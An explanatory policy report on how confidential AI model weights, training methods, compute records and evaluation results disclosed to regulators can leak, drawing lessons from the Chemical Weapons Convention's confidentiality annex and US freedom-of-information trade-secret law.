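# Protecting proprietary AI model and compute data disclosed to national and international authorities

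## What AI developers hand to authorities and how it can get out

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Only the few companies that build such models know most of what a government would need to judge them, including how the training went, which machines were used and what the models can do without their safeguards. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office (a unit of the European Commission) may evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access to the model, including its source code. Providers who refuse face fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* summary. A regulation that sets out how these evaluations work entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The United States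 has kept to a voluntary scheme. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to speed up AI innovation and improve security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that, under the order, developers may give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

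An AI company that discloses model or compute data to authorities gives them information that a competitor would pay for. The usual protection is a confidentiality guarantee, a rule in a statute, treaty or contract that obliges the recipient to keep the material secret, and often to guard it in certain ways and use it only for a stated task. Lawyers sort the protected material into two overlapping classes. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that hands over a secret without conditions may therefore struggle to argue later that it took such steps. Confidential business information is the wider class of commercial information that a law protects from disclosure. It includes trade secrets as well as other facts, such as the electricity use of a single data centre.

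### What a rival or a hostile state would gain

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for training. They need enough computing power and the network's architecture (its layout), which they might infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, a million words of output cost less than seven dollars.

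The arithmetic of copying is just as lopsided. Take a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second line can transfer it in a little over two hours. At two bytes per weight, the size and transfer time both double. An owner can change stolen passwords but has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights. Deleting the authority's copy doesn't affect the thief's, which runs without any connection to the developer. The thief can also strip out the safeguards and pass on the altered model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. The stolen model will lose commercial value as newer ones appear, but it may stay just as useful to somebody planning an attack.

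RAND, relying on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, concluded that a leading model had leaked and could not be recovered at least once, and perhaps twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both findings can be true if a leak by someone with permission to hold the weights does not count as theft, and authorities have to worry about that kind of leak. Weight files are large, which makes them easier to monitor than small files.

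Training details (the data, methods, settings and architecture behind a model) have no such size. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of the methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted a panel of 20 specialists, who thought that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. The study's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Stealing such an idea does not give a thief a working model, and a thief without chips, data and engineers may gain nothing from it. But a well-equipped rival can apply it to every later model it builds, which is why the study rates certain methods as more valuable, in some respects, than any single set of weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

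A rival's engineers cannot unlearn a method, so this harm also lasts for as long as the method would otherwise have stayed secret. That may be weeks or years, depending on how soon another laboratory finds the same method. Training data tends to be a weaker secret, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

Compute data are records of the chips, data centres and processing that a developer uses to train or run models. Somebody who knows how many chips a training run used, and for how long, can estimate the size of a model before its release. The best public account of why companies guard such records concerns a 2024 EU energy regulation that covers all large data centres, whether or not they run AI. It requires operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing demand to report energy use, water use and other indicators to a European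 database. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a post by London barristers, reproduces Microsoft's case for keeping the figures for each site secret. Microsoft argued that electricity and traffic figures would show competitors where demand is strong and so where to invest, that total bandwidth would let an attacker work out how much traffic it takes to knock a site offline, and that some discreet sites hold government data. Microsoft had an obvious interest in making these arguments, though the one about attacks does not depend on who makes it. Much of this information goes out of date as operators add machines, but a building's location does not.

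Evaluation results record what a model did under test, for instance whether it could help a novice with a cyberattack. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should pass to their foreign counterparts. She points out that a leaked result can steer a competitor or a malicious group towards research it would not otherwise have tried. Leaks of detailed test methods are also a risk, because the techniques that draw a dangerous ability out of a model in a laboratory also work outside it. By default, she would withhold from the wider group of counterparts any results shared before a model's release, and decide case by case after release.

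Incident reports describe something that went wrong, such as a break-in at a developer. A detailed report shows the company's weak points, and Thurnherr warns that it could make theft of a model more likely. The company can prevent much of this harm by fixing the weaknesses before the report circulates, but that will not prevent embarrassment or a lawsuit.

### On the premises, over an interface, or by copy

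How much proprietary data an authority holds depends on how its staff access the model. Inspectors can work on the developer's premises and machines, and leave with little more than notes. They can also send inputs through an interface and read the outputs, while the model stays on the developer's servers. Or the developer can hand over a copy of the weights, which the authority then has to store and protect.

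Under Article 2 of the new EU regulation, access may include application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one program queries another), internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. An expert could examine the weights on the provider's own machines without receiving a copy. Each Commission decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access.

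How much of a model outsiders can access is separate from where they access it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs only), grey-box access (some of the model's internal signals) and white-box access (everything, including the ability to retrain the model). White-box work can take place on the developer's premises without any files leaving the building. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers often get only black-box access through an API, at the developer's discretion.

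When authorities use a model through an interface, the weights stay with the developer, but other information can still leak. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words, may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. Outputs are also valuable. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies warned that Chinese AI companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models to train their own, a technique called distillation (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). Those campaigns did not depend on any authority's account. A stolen test account would yield fewer outputs, but it might give access to an unreleased model or a version without refusals. The developer can stop further losses by cancelling the account.

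Authorities keep the least data when they inspect it on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues list the usual safeguards from other industries, including on-site document rooms, escorts and personnel screening, and note that these take staff time, which developers may not have to spare. Even with these safeguards, an inspector can still remember a training method.

### From the firm to other states

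Suppose an unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws without human help, and its developer sends the test report to an authority (a government body that receives information from firms under a law or a voluntary arrangement). At this point the developer knows who has the report, a statute or contract binds the recipient, and the developer can go to court over a breach.

A treaty may oblige the state to pass the report to an international body, an organisation that states create by treaty to receive information from them or to inspect sites. The body's staff are bound by the treaty's own secrecy rules (the Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex of them). The body may then pass the report to other member states, whose officials are bound by their own national law. The developer has no contract with these officials and may never learn that they have the report. The implementing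 law of the developer's home state, the national statute that turns treaty duties into duties on firms, does not apply to them.

For AI, the later links are mostly not in operation. The closest existing equivalent is a network of national AI safety institutes, which first met in 2024. Its members undertook to share evaluation results and other findings "as appropriate". Thurnherr recommends against sharing weights, proprietary datasets or access to unreleased models through that network, but leaves open some exchange with a trusted ally.

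Each extra holder of a report adds to the risk of a leak. If each holder had a 2 per cent chance of losing the report in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten holders would lose it that year would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The 2 per cent figure is only illustrative, and real holders differ, so one careless ministry could add more risk than nine careful ones.

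Authorities do not have to pass on everything they receive, though. In the EU's data-centre database, the Commission sees the figures for every site, each member state sees those for its own territory, and the public sees only totals. Similarly, an authority could tell its partners that a model failed a test without sharing the report.

### Four ways out

Information can get out anywhere along the chain through lawful disclosure, a leak by an insider, theft by an outsider, or official use for another purpose. A rule that blocks one route may not block the others.

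Lawful disclosure happens when a holder releases material because the law requires it, usually after a public request for records. Microsoft said it was worried about competitors and campaign groups requesting the data-centre figures, and the final EU text makes the figures for individual sites confidential. Barristers at Landmark Chambers doubt that a blanket secrecy clause is compatible with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information that requires authorities to weigh each request. In May 2026 EU lawmakers pressed the Commission to drop the clause (Pollet, 2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*). Companies may therefore lose this protection after they have handed over their data.

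Insider leaks come from people with permission to see the material, such as officials, contractors and outside evaluators. These leaks can be accidental. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Criminal penalties may deter an official from selling a file, but they do less to prevent one from talking too freely at a conference.

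Legal secrecy duties do almost nothing to stop theft by outsiders, such as hackers or foreign intelligence services, so protection depends on the authority's security. An authority that collects files from several developers may also be a more attractive target than any one developer.

Officials can also misuse disclosed information within government by using it for another purpose. For example, a company might report a dangerous AI capability to a safety body, and another department might use the report to fine the company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting scheme, lists regulatory liability, trade-secret leakage and reputational damage among the risks from which companies need protection. The standard remedy is a purpose limit, a rule that officials may use information only for the task for which they collected it. The drawback is that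 officials who come across evidence of an unrelated offence may be unable to act on it.

The conditions in Executive Order 14409 on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, use and nondisclosure touch on all four routes. But the order calls only for "appropriate" requirements, so whoever writes the agreements decides their substance.

### What the guarantees are supposed to achieve

Secrecy leaves the public and independent researchers with less information. Whether it is justified depends largely on whether confidentiality guarantees make firms comply more fully and make states more willing to share what they hold with each other and with international bodies.

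The case for giving firms confidentiality guarantees is that they can withhold much of the useful information. Thurnherr argues that companies that lose trust in an institute may hold back information no law compels them to share, and that the institute may not know what to ask for. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers governments evaluation results and mitigation plans "subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures". The opposing concern is that firms will use confidentiality as a pretext for avoiding oversight. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci contends that under the AI Act's confidentiality article, firms can often obstruct or delay a regulator merely by claiming secrecy.

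The data-centre database offers first, rough evidence on whether secrecy encourages reporting. Sources told Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if site-level figures became public. Yet even with secrecy, only 36 per cent of eligible data centres, around 770, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80 per cent of the data accurate and reliable. Secrecy was plainly not enough to get most eligible data centres to report, though reporting might have been lower still without it.

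Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that others do the same, and that the checking could itself expose sensitive information. A guarantee of confidentiality helps when a state fears that the recipient will fail to protect its report, but it is of little use when the recipient is a rival government that would learn from the report just by reading it.

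## How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects company secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make medicines, pesticides and plastics, so the ban would be hard to enforce without checking ordinary factories. For example, thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard agent in one chemical step. Foreign inspectors therefore visit private plants under the treaty, and they may see information that would be valuable to the owner's competitors. A treaty that sent inspectors to AI developers would raise much the same problem.

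The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. The main secrecy rules are in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), which is part of the treaty and so binds every member state as well as the inspectors.

### What chemical companies were afraid of

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examines how the treaty would affect industry. Two congressional intelligence committees requested it while American officials were preparing to submit the treaty to the Senate. The study explains that chemical companies often leave their best ideas unpatented, because a patent requires the owner to publish the idea and some countries do little to stop copying. Secrecy is then the only protection for details such as the order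 in which a plant feeds ingredients into a reactor, or a small change in pressure at the right moment. These details can be worth a great deal. The study estimates that each new drug of the 1980s took an average of about $194 million and 12 years to develop.

Companies worried that an inspector with the right training could learn such details by looking around the plant. Container labels show who supplies the ingredients and how pure they are, and instrument panels show temperatures and pressures. Residue from a valve may contain traces of other products made on the same equipment. In a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how that plant operated and was assigned to act as a spy. By looking around and reading the plant's records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office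 thought this might be a worst case, since he had two and a half days to spy, had no inspection duties and was less closely supervised than his colleagues.

Companies also worried that their paperwork would reveal secrets. A study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, found that many companies already obtained their competitors' regulatory filings by hiring law firms or consultants to request them anonymously. It also found that a trained engineer could combine individually harmless facts to reconstruct a secret process. The industry wanted to declare production in broad ranges instead of exact figures, and to have a clearer exemption from public records requests.

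The Office concluded that inspections "may only marginally increase the threat" of industrial espionage. To steal a particular secret, a spy would have to join the OPCW, be assigned to inspect the right plant and know what to look for. Bribing an employee would almost certainly be easier. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied had faced attempts to steal their information, and current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the incidents. Only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed replied, and victims had more reason to reply, so these figures probably overstate the problem. They still support the Office's argument, which depends only on spies already having easier ways to get secrets.

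The industry's behaviour is some of the best evidence on whether secrecy rules make companies more cooperative. The Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American production capacity, had supported a global ban since 1978, because it wanted to help write the rules and because opposing a ban on poison gas would have looked terrible. In June 1991 it joined foreign trade bodies in asking negotiators to inspect many more kinds of plant than planned, provided that the procedures protected legitimate business interests. Companies were thus willing to accept wider inspections in return for protection. But wider inspections would also have shifted part of the burden onto plants outside the West, so the offer was not purely a response to the secrecy rules.

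### Collecting little and telling few people

Part A of the Convention's four-part Confidentiality Annex begins by limiting what the OPCW may collect. The OPCW may require only the minimum it needs to do its work promptly, and it must specify as precisely as possible what information it will have access to. It cannot leak information it never receives, so this limit is the only rule in the Annex that does not depend on the people holding the information behaving well.

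Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the workings of the treaty. Companies cannot designate information themselves and must rely on their government to do so. Inside the OPCW, only people who need a piece of confidential information for their work may have it. Staff must store it securely and, as far as verification allows, in a form that hides which plant it came from. The OPCW may publish general information about the treaty in line with its member states' decisions, and may release any information with the express consent of the state concerned.

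Part B covers staff. Each job description specifies what confidential information its holder may see. Staff may never disclose such information to unauthorised people, even after they leave, and each also signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the following five years. A state must receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory. Inspectors may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to the treaty.

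The Annex calls for a classification system but does not set one out. Member states adopted a three-level system in 1997 as part of the Policy on Confidentiality, which the OPCW (2017) has since revised.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudice to the treaty, or to the interests of a state, company or citizen | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
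| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage to the same interests | Unpublished information about production processes, inspection reports |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples, process diagrams, site photographs, detailed customer lists |

A state can classify its annual declaration at any of the three levels. If it submits information that appears confidential but has no classification, the Director-General assigns a provisional one and asks the state to confirm it. The OPCW cannot lower the classification of a state's information without that state's written consent. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit.

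### A declaration's journey to The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Thiodiglycol, a weapon ingredient, is in Schedule 2, the middle group. Companies must report weapon ingredients in that group starting at one tonne a year, and routine inspections start above ten, so an American factory that makes 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is subject to both. The company must report how much it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year, and what it expects to do in the next.

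A company reports first to its own government. Every member state must have a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on the state's behalf. In the United States this is the State Department, while the Commerce Department writes the reporting regulations for industry. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, advised governments to have companies mark their confidential business information to match the OPCW's confidentiality levels and send the marked material separately. They added that a National Authority need not rely only on the company's markings, so it may disagree with a company that marks its whole report as secret.

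The National Authority combines the company's figures with other companies', classifies the result and sends it to the OPCW in The Hague. The company cannot block this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the US government will provide confidential business information to the OPCW's staff, or to other member states, where the treaty provides for it. The OPCW keeps a register of the staff who regularly handle each state's confidential information, and it records every access. Staff need case-by-case written authorisation for Highly Protected material.

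The OPCW then routinely passes the annual declarations to the other member states. Members joined on the understanding that they could check on each other, so the Annex entitles them to whatever data they need to be confident that the others are complying. A declaration's classification level governs how people must handle it, not who may receive it, so even a Highly Protected declaration goes to the other members if the treaty requires it. The treaty had 135 member states by August 2000.

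Each country that receives a declaration must protect it at least as well as it protects comparable information of its own, and must explain how it handles the declaration if the OPCW asks. Protection is therefore uneven, because some countries may have much weaker safeguards than others. Companies can tolerate the system partly because declarations mainly contain quantities, while the process details competitors would most want usually stay at the plant.

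Tanzman and Kellman suggested that protecting business information might encourage companies to report, but said that reporting duties without penalties would probably produce too little compliance. They were offering legal advice and did not measure reporting rates. Canada allowed up to five years in prison for failing to report, and Switzerland allowed fines of up to a million francs. Countries tended to adopt secrecy rules and penalties together, so it is hard to tell how much of the reporting each produced.

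### An inspection under managed access

The OPCW may then visit the factory. For a Schedule 2 plant, it gives 48 hours' notice, stays up to 96 hours and comes at most twice a year. The government will already have had a chance to reject individual inspectors it does not trust. A rejection takes effect after 30 days, so a state cannot use one to delay an imminent inspection.

The OPCW and the state usually draw up a facility agreement before or during the first visit. It sets out which areas the inspectors may enter, which records they may read, where they may take samples and what must stay on site. Paragraph 13 of the Annex lets states take whatever measures they think necessary to protect confidentiality, as long as they still demonstrate compliance. The host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Under paragraph 14, inspectors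 must work in the least intrusive way that still lets them do their job. They must also consider the host's proposals for protecting sensitive material at any stage of the visit.

Under managed access, inspectors see enough to check compliance and the host hides the rest. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a company can plan a route that avoids unrelated areas, train senior managers as escorts, cover equipment with screens, switch off computers and remove documents. Many of these steps are cheap. For example, a plant might tape over a gauge or turn a label to the wall instead of building a cover for a machine.

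A company that keeps inspectors out of a room to protect its secrets must satisfy them in some other way that nothing illegal is happening there. The Policy on Confidentiality also bars states from using confidentiality to conceal a violation. Inspectors and hosts therefore have to negotiate over each hidden object, and the treaty has no formula for settling disagreements.

Records are harder to protect than machines, because inspectors may need production figures to check that the factory's declaration is true. The OPCW mostly handles this by letting inspectors read process diagrams and similar material during the visit while the plant keeps the documents. During one American trial inspection, the company provided a locked container on site for papers the team would need on its next visit. The inspectors left with some calculations and sketches but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.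 An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and if necessary the OPCW must make it less sensitive before sharing it with anyone beyond its own staff and the inspected state.

Samples could also reveal more than inspectors need to know. The Office described a "blinded" instrument whose software would compare a sample with a library of banned chemicals and show only the matches. But matches come as probabilities, so an analyst often has to look at the underlying data to judge them. An entirely new poison would also be missing from the library, and hiding the raw data that might reveal it, to protect the company's secrets, would make such a weapon easier to conceal.

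None of these measures can erase what an inspector remembers. The Policy recognises that people can take in information through any of the senses and even carry it away on their clothes.

### When a secret gets out

Part D of the Annex sets out what happens after a breach. The Director-General must investigate promptly if there is enough indication that one occurred, or if a member state alleges one. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. The OPCW itself is not liable for breaches by its staff. Breaches involving both a member state and the OPCW go to the Commission for the settlement of disputes related to confidentiality (the Confidentiality Commission). The conference of all member states appoints its members.

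The procedure leaves companies in a weak position. A company has no right under the Annex to start an investigation or bring a case before the Commission, so it has to persuade its government to act. The waiver of immunity may also achieve little. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a waiver has practical effect only if the accused inspector is in the custody of a government able and willing to prosecute. The Office did not think simply weakening immunity was the answer, because a state violating the treaty could then frighten honest inspectors with false accusations of spying.

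The Annex also does not compensate companies for secrets lost under the Convention. The Office considered several ways to provide compensation, including an international fund, an industry-run insurance scheme and suits against the US government. American taxpayers would have paid about a quarter of the cost of an international fund, whoever was at fault. Suits could have left the government paying for secrets that companies had lost in some other way.

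### What Congress added

Congress passed an implementing law in October 1998, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, that gives American companies far more protection than the treaty does. A company that believes OPCW staff divulged or took its secrets without authorisation can sue the United States for taking its property without fair compensation. It can also sue for damages over other wrongful acts by the inspectors. The government gives up its usual immunity in both kinds of case.

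In a suit over lost property, a company must first give the State Department a year's notice, during which the government must seek a remedy by diplomacy or under the treaty. The company must then make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to support its claim if nobody rebuts it. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim. This is more generous to companies than the Office's suggested compromise, which would have required the company to show that it had more likely than not lost the secret through the inspection. The court must also consider how valuable the secret was, how available it was and whether the same technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

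If the United States has to pay because of a foreign inspector's conduct, the law requires it to impose sanctions for at least ten years on him and on any foreign company that knowingly helped him disclose the secret. The sanctions include blocked assets, a ban on American bank loans and the loss of landing rights for aircraft. A government that knowingly helped can lose American aid and arms sales for at least five years, although the President may waive this on national security grounds. Visa bans apply to OPCW employees whose wilful disclosures led to American liability, to people who traffic in the stolen information, and to the spouses and minor children of both groups.

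Most of these penalties apply only after someone wins a case against the United States, so an inspector who leaves no evidence has little to fear from them. A foreign intelligence service may also not care about losing landing rights.

U.S. law also protects confidential business information that the government receives under the treaty. The information is exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. Officials who knowingly disclose it to an unauthorised person can go to prison for up to five years, and these rules also apply to OPCW staff. However, the government must share the information with the OPCW and other member states under the treaty, and with congressional committees that ask for it. It must also release information if it decides that disclosure is in the national interest, in which case the company normally gets 30 days'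 notice and can have a hearing on its objections.

The broadest exception requires that the information go to other federal agencies for the enforcement of this law "or any other law". If a chemical company reports its production for arms control, another agency could therefore use the figures in an unrelated case. According to Tanzman and Kellman, Germany instead limited the purposes for which any authority handling the data may use it. For companies worried about how their own government will use the information, the German rule offers more protection than all the American sanctions on foreigners.

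The U.S. Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions, according to Clinton (1997) in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. Condition 18 prohibits sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis. The President certified this in a document that the U.S. Congress published. The condition keeps residues that could reveal a secret process under the jurisdiction of American courts, but it also prevents the OPCW from getting a second analysis abroad. If every state adopted the same condition, inspectors could not send samples out of any country they inspected.

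The U.S. Senate (1997) also set the condition that the OPCW have an independent internal office to check every year that it was storing and handling confidential information securely. Until the President certified that the office existed, the United States would withhold half of its regular contribution, except in the first year. U.S. funding thus secured oversight of the OPCW that a single company could not have obtained.

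### A clean record, and how much it proves

It is hard to establish how well these rules have worked. OPCW inspectors have visited industrial sites thousands of times since 1997, and there is no well-known case of an inspector passing a company's secrets to a competitor. The Confidentiality Commission does not appear to have had any disputes to settle. The OPCW has had security troubles, notably an attempted intrusion in 2018 and leaks of internal papers in 2019, but those mainly concerned its work on chemical attacks, not industry's secrets.

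A record like this leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, a problem the Office of Technology Assessment foresaw in 1993. Often the first sign of a theft is that a foreign competitor starts selling a similar product at a lower price. By then the company may not know whether an inspector leaked the secret, an employee was bribed, or a rival developed the product independently. The inspection reports that might help trace a leak are confidential, which makes detection harder still. A company that suspects a theft may also prefer to say nothing, since a public complaint would draw attention to the loss.

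A rough calculation shows how much a clean record can tell us. Suppose that victims detect one theft in 20 and trace it to an inspection, and that each theft has the same chance of detection independently of the others. The chance that every theft goes undetected is then:

- 10 thefts: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent
- 50 thefts: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent
- 100 thefts: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

If one in 20 thefts were detected, a record with no known thefts would make a hundred very unlikely, but ten would still be plausible. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and if it is lower, even a hundred thefts could have gone unnoticed.

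There are reasons to think that the true number of thefts is small. The Office's argument that spies have easier options still holds, and the most sensitive papers rarely leave the plant. American companies have had a strong incentive to come forward since 1998, because they can sue their government without first proving their whole case. If they had good evidence of theft, at least some of them would probably have sued. Their silence is therefore better evidence that theft is rare than silence from firms in countries that offer no compensation.

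The Office made a similar argument, taking comfort that no state or plant operator had ever accused the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, of compromising trade secrets. But thefts may have gone undetected there too. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that inspections have not caused the frequent and obvious losses that some companies feared.

### What would carry over to model weights

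The Convention's most useful lesson for AI is to keep sensitive material on site. A chemical inspector can read a process diagram at the plant without taking a copy to The Hague. AI inspectors could likewise test a model on the developer's premises and report only the results that bear on compliance. The rules on access logs, advance notice of staff clearances and the rejection of individual inspectors would also work for AI with little change. Facility agreements would too, and they could list in advance the servers inspectors may use, the tests they may run and the files they may take away.

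Compute data resemble chemical declarations. A treaty might require reports on how many chips a data centre has and how much computing a training run used, just as the OPCW requires reports on how many tonnes a factory made. Developers could ask to report in ranges, as chemical companies did. Ranges would be less useful the more closely a treaty limit depends on exact numbers, because a developer that reports a wide range could be on either side of the limit.

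Covering up sensitive items during an inspection would work less well for AI than for chemical plants. An inspector can often confirm that a chemical plant is not making weapons without learning the company's recipe, because the evidence for each is in different places. For example, the company can tape over a temperature gauge and the inspector can still test a sample. With AI, the inspector may have to test the very thing the developer most wants to hide. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends on its weights, and nobody can find out by inspecting the building. Testing the model through an interface would keep the weights hidden but rule out some of the deeper tests.

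The OPCW also tries to store information in a form that does not identify the plant, which helps when there are thousands of plants. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so anyone who received a report on an unnamed developer with an enormous data centre and an unreleased model would recognise the company, even if the report were classified.

Routinely sharing declarations would be riskier still under an AI treaty. A report describing how a model found a way into a power grid could help another state do the same, whereas a declaration that a factory made eight tonnes of a solvent reveals little of military value. If the treaty copied the chemical rules, every member would be entitled to any data it needed to check on the others, however highly classified. The drafters would have to decide whether a summary, such as a statement that a developer met the agreed limit,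 would satisfy the other members. The chemical treaty offers little guidance here because its members insisted on seeing the declarations themselves.

Companies seeking compensation may find stolen weights easier to identify than a stolen chemical process, because a copied file matches the original number for number and independent work will rarely produce the same file. This advantage shrinks if the thief alters the weights or keeps them private, and a match does not show which of several holders leaked them. Theft of training methods is as hard to prove as theft of chemical recipes, since a competing laboratory may well have had the same idea.

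The bigger difficulty is that compensation comes after the harm. A chemical company that loses a secret process loses profits, which a court can estimate and a government can repay. If a hostile group obtains the weights of a dangerous model, the victims may have no connection to the company, and neither a damages award nor ten years of sanctions will recover the copy. Most of the protection for weights therefore has to come before the inspection, from rules that prevent anyone from making a copy.

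## Freedom-of-information exemptions and trade-secret law

Congress wrote special secrecy rules for chemical-weapons reports, but only general law governs access to much of the other information companies give to governments. Access laws let members of the public request government records and set out when officials may refuse. Other laws punish officials who leak a company's secrets, or require the government to compensate the company when it publishes them. These general laws apply to reports that AI developers file with authorities wherever AI legislation has no rules of its own.

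### What "confidential" has meant in American law

The Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, lists nine grounds for refusing a request, called exemptions. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information from outside the federal government. The Department of Justice explains in its guide to the Act that courts read "trade secret" narrowly here. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, limited the term to a secret plan, formula, process or device with a direct link to making goods. This definition covers a drug's formula but not the way a finished airbag performs.

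Most disputes are therefore about the wider class of commercial information, especially the meaning of "confidential", which Congress did not define. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted records on the companies that ran concessions in national parks. The D.C. Circuit ruled that commercial information was confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. Later courts added a third ground, damage to the effectiveness of a government programme.

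In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit limited its 1974 *National Parks* test for confidential commercial information to information that companies had to provide. The case concerned safety reports that an institute of nuclear power companies gave the regulator voluntarily. For volunteered information, the court asked only whether the supplier customarily kept it from the public, because a company that doesn't have to share its papers can stop sharing them. Under this rule, an AI developer that volunteered a report would have had more protection than one that filed the same report under a legal duty.

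The Supreme Court ended the split in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for every store's annual food-stamp sales from 2005 to 2010. The department released the names of more than 321,000 stores but withheld their sales. At a two-day trial, witnesses testified that grocers spend time and money estimating their rivals' sales and would get the actual figures for free. The judge found that disclosure could cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the release. When the department chose not to appeal, a grocers' trade association did.

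All nine justices thought the 1974 test too demanding. Six held that "confidential" simply means private or secret. Commercial information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The majority did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, since the grocers had one. Justice Breyer, writing for the other three, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He argued that people only file requests for information they can't find elsewhere, so a company's keeping something private cannot be reason enough to withhold it.

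Lower courts have since differed on whether information is confidential only if the agency assured the company it would keep it private. Trial judges in Washington, D.C., treat the lack of an assurance as one factor among several. Other courts have assumed that an assurance is required, though an agency can give it implicitly by having long kept similar records private. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, companies usually cannot claim confidentiality for information that an agency told them it would publish. A sentence on a government form can therefore determine whether a developer's data is protected.

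Harm still matters to some extent because a 2016 amendment allows an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts in Washington and New York look for harm to the company's business. A federal court in northern California considered the loss of privacy sufficient harm, because requiring more would bring back the test that the Supreme Court had just abolished.

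### Government test results and the other exemptions

Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government generates itself, which matters for AI because officials may test models as well as collect reports about them. In 1969 a court held that the government's own test results on hearing aids fell outside the exemption, although the manufacturers had supplied the devices. However, an appeals court later protected inspectors' notes on the weight, colour and sugar content of raisins at a packing plant. A federal laboratory's test of an unreleased model looks more like the hearing-aid case, since officials design and run the test. But the results might also reveal features of the model that its developer has kept private, and a court could treat those as the developer's information.

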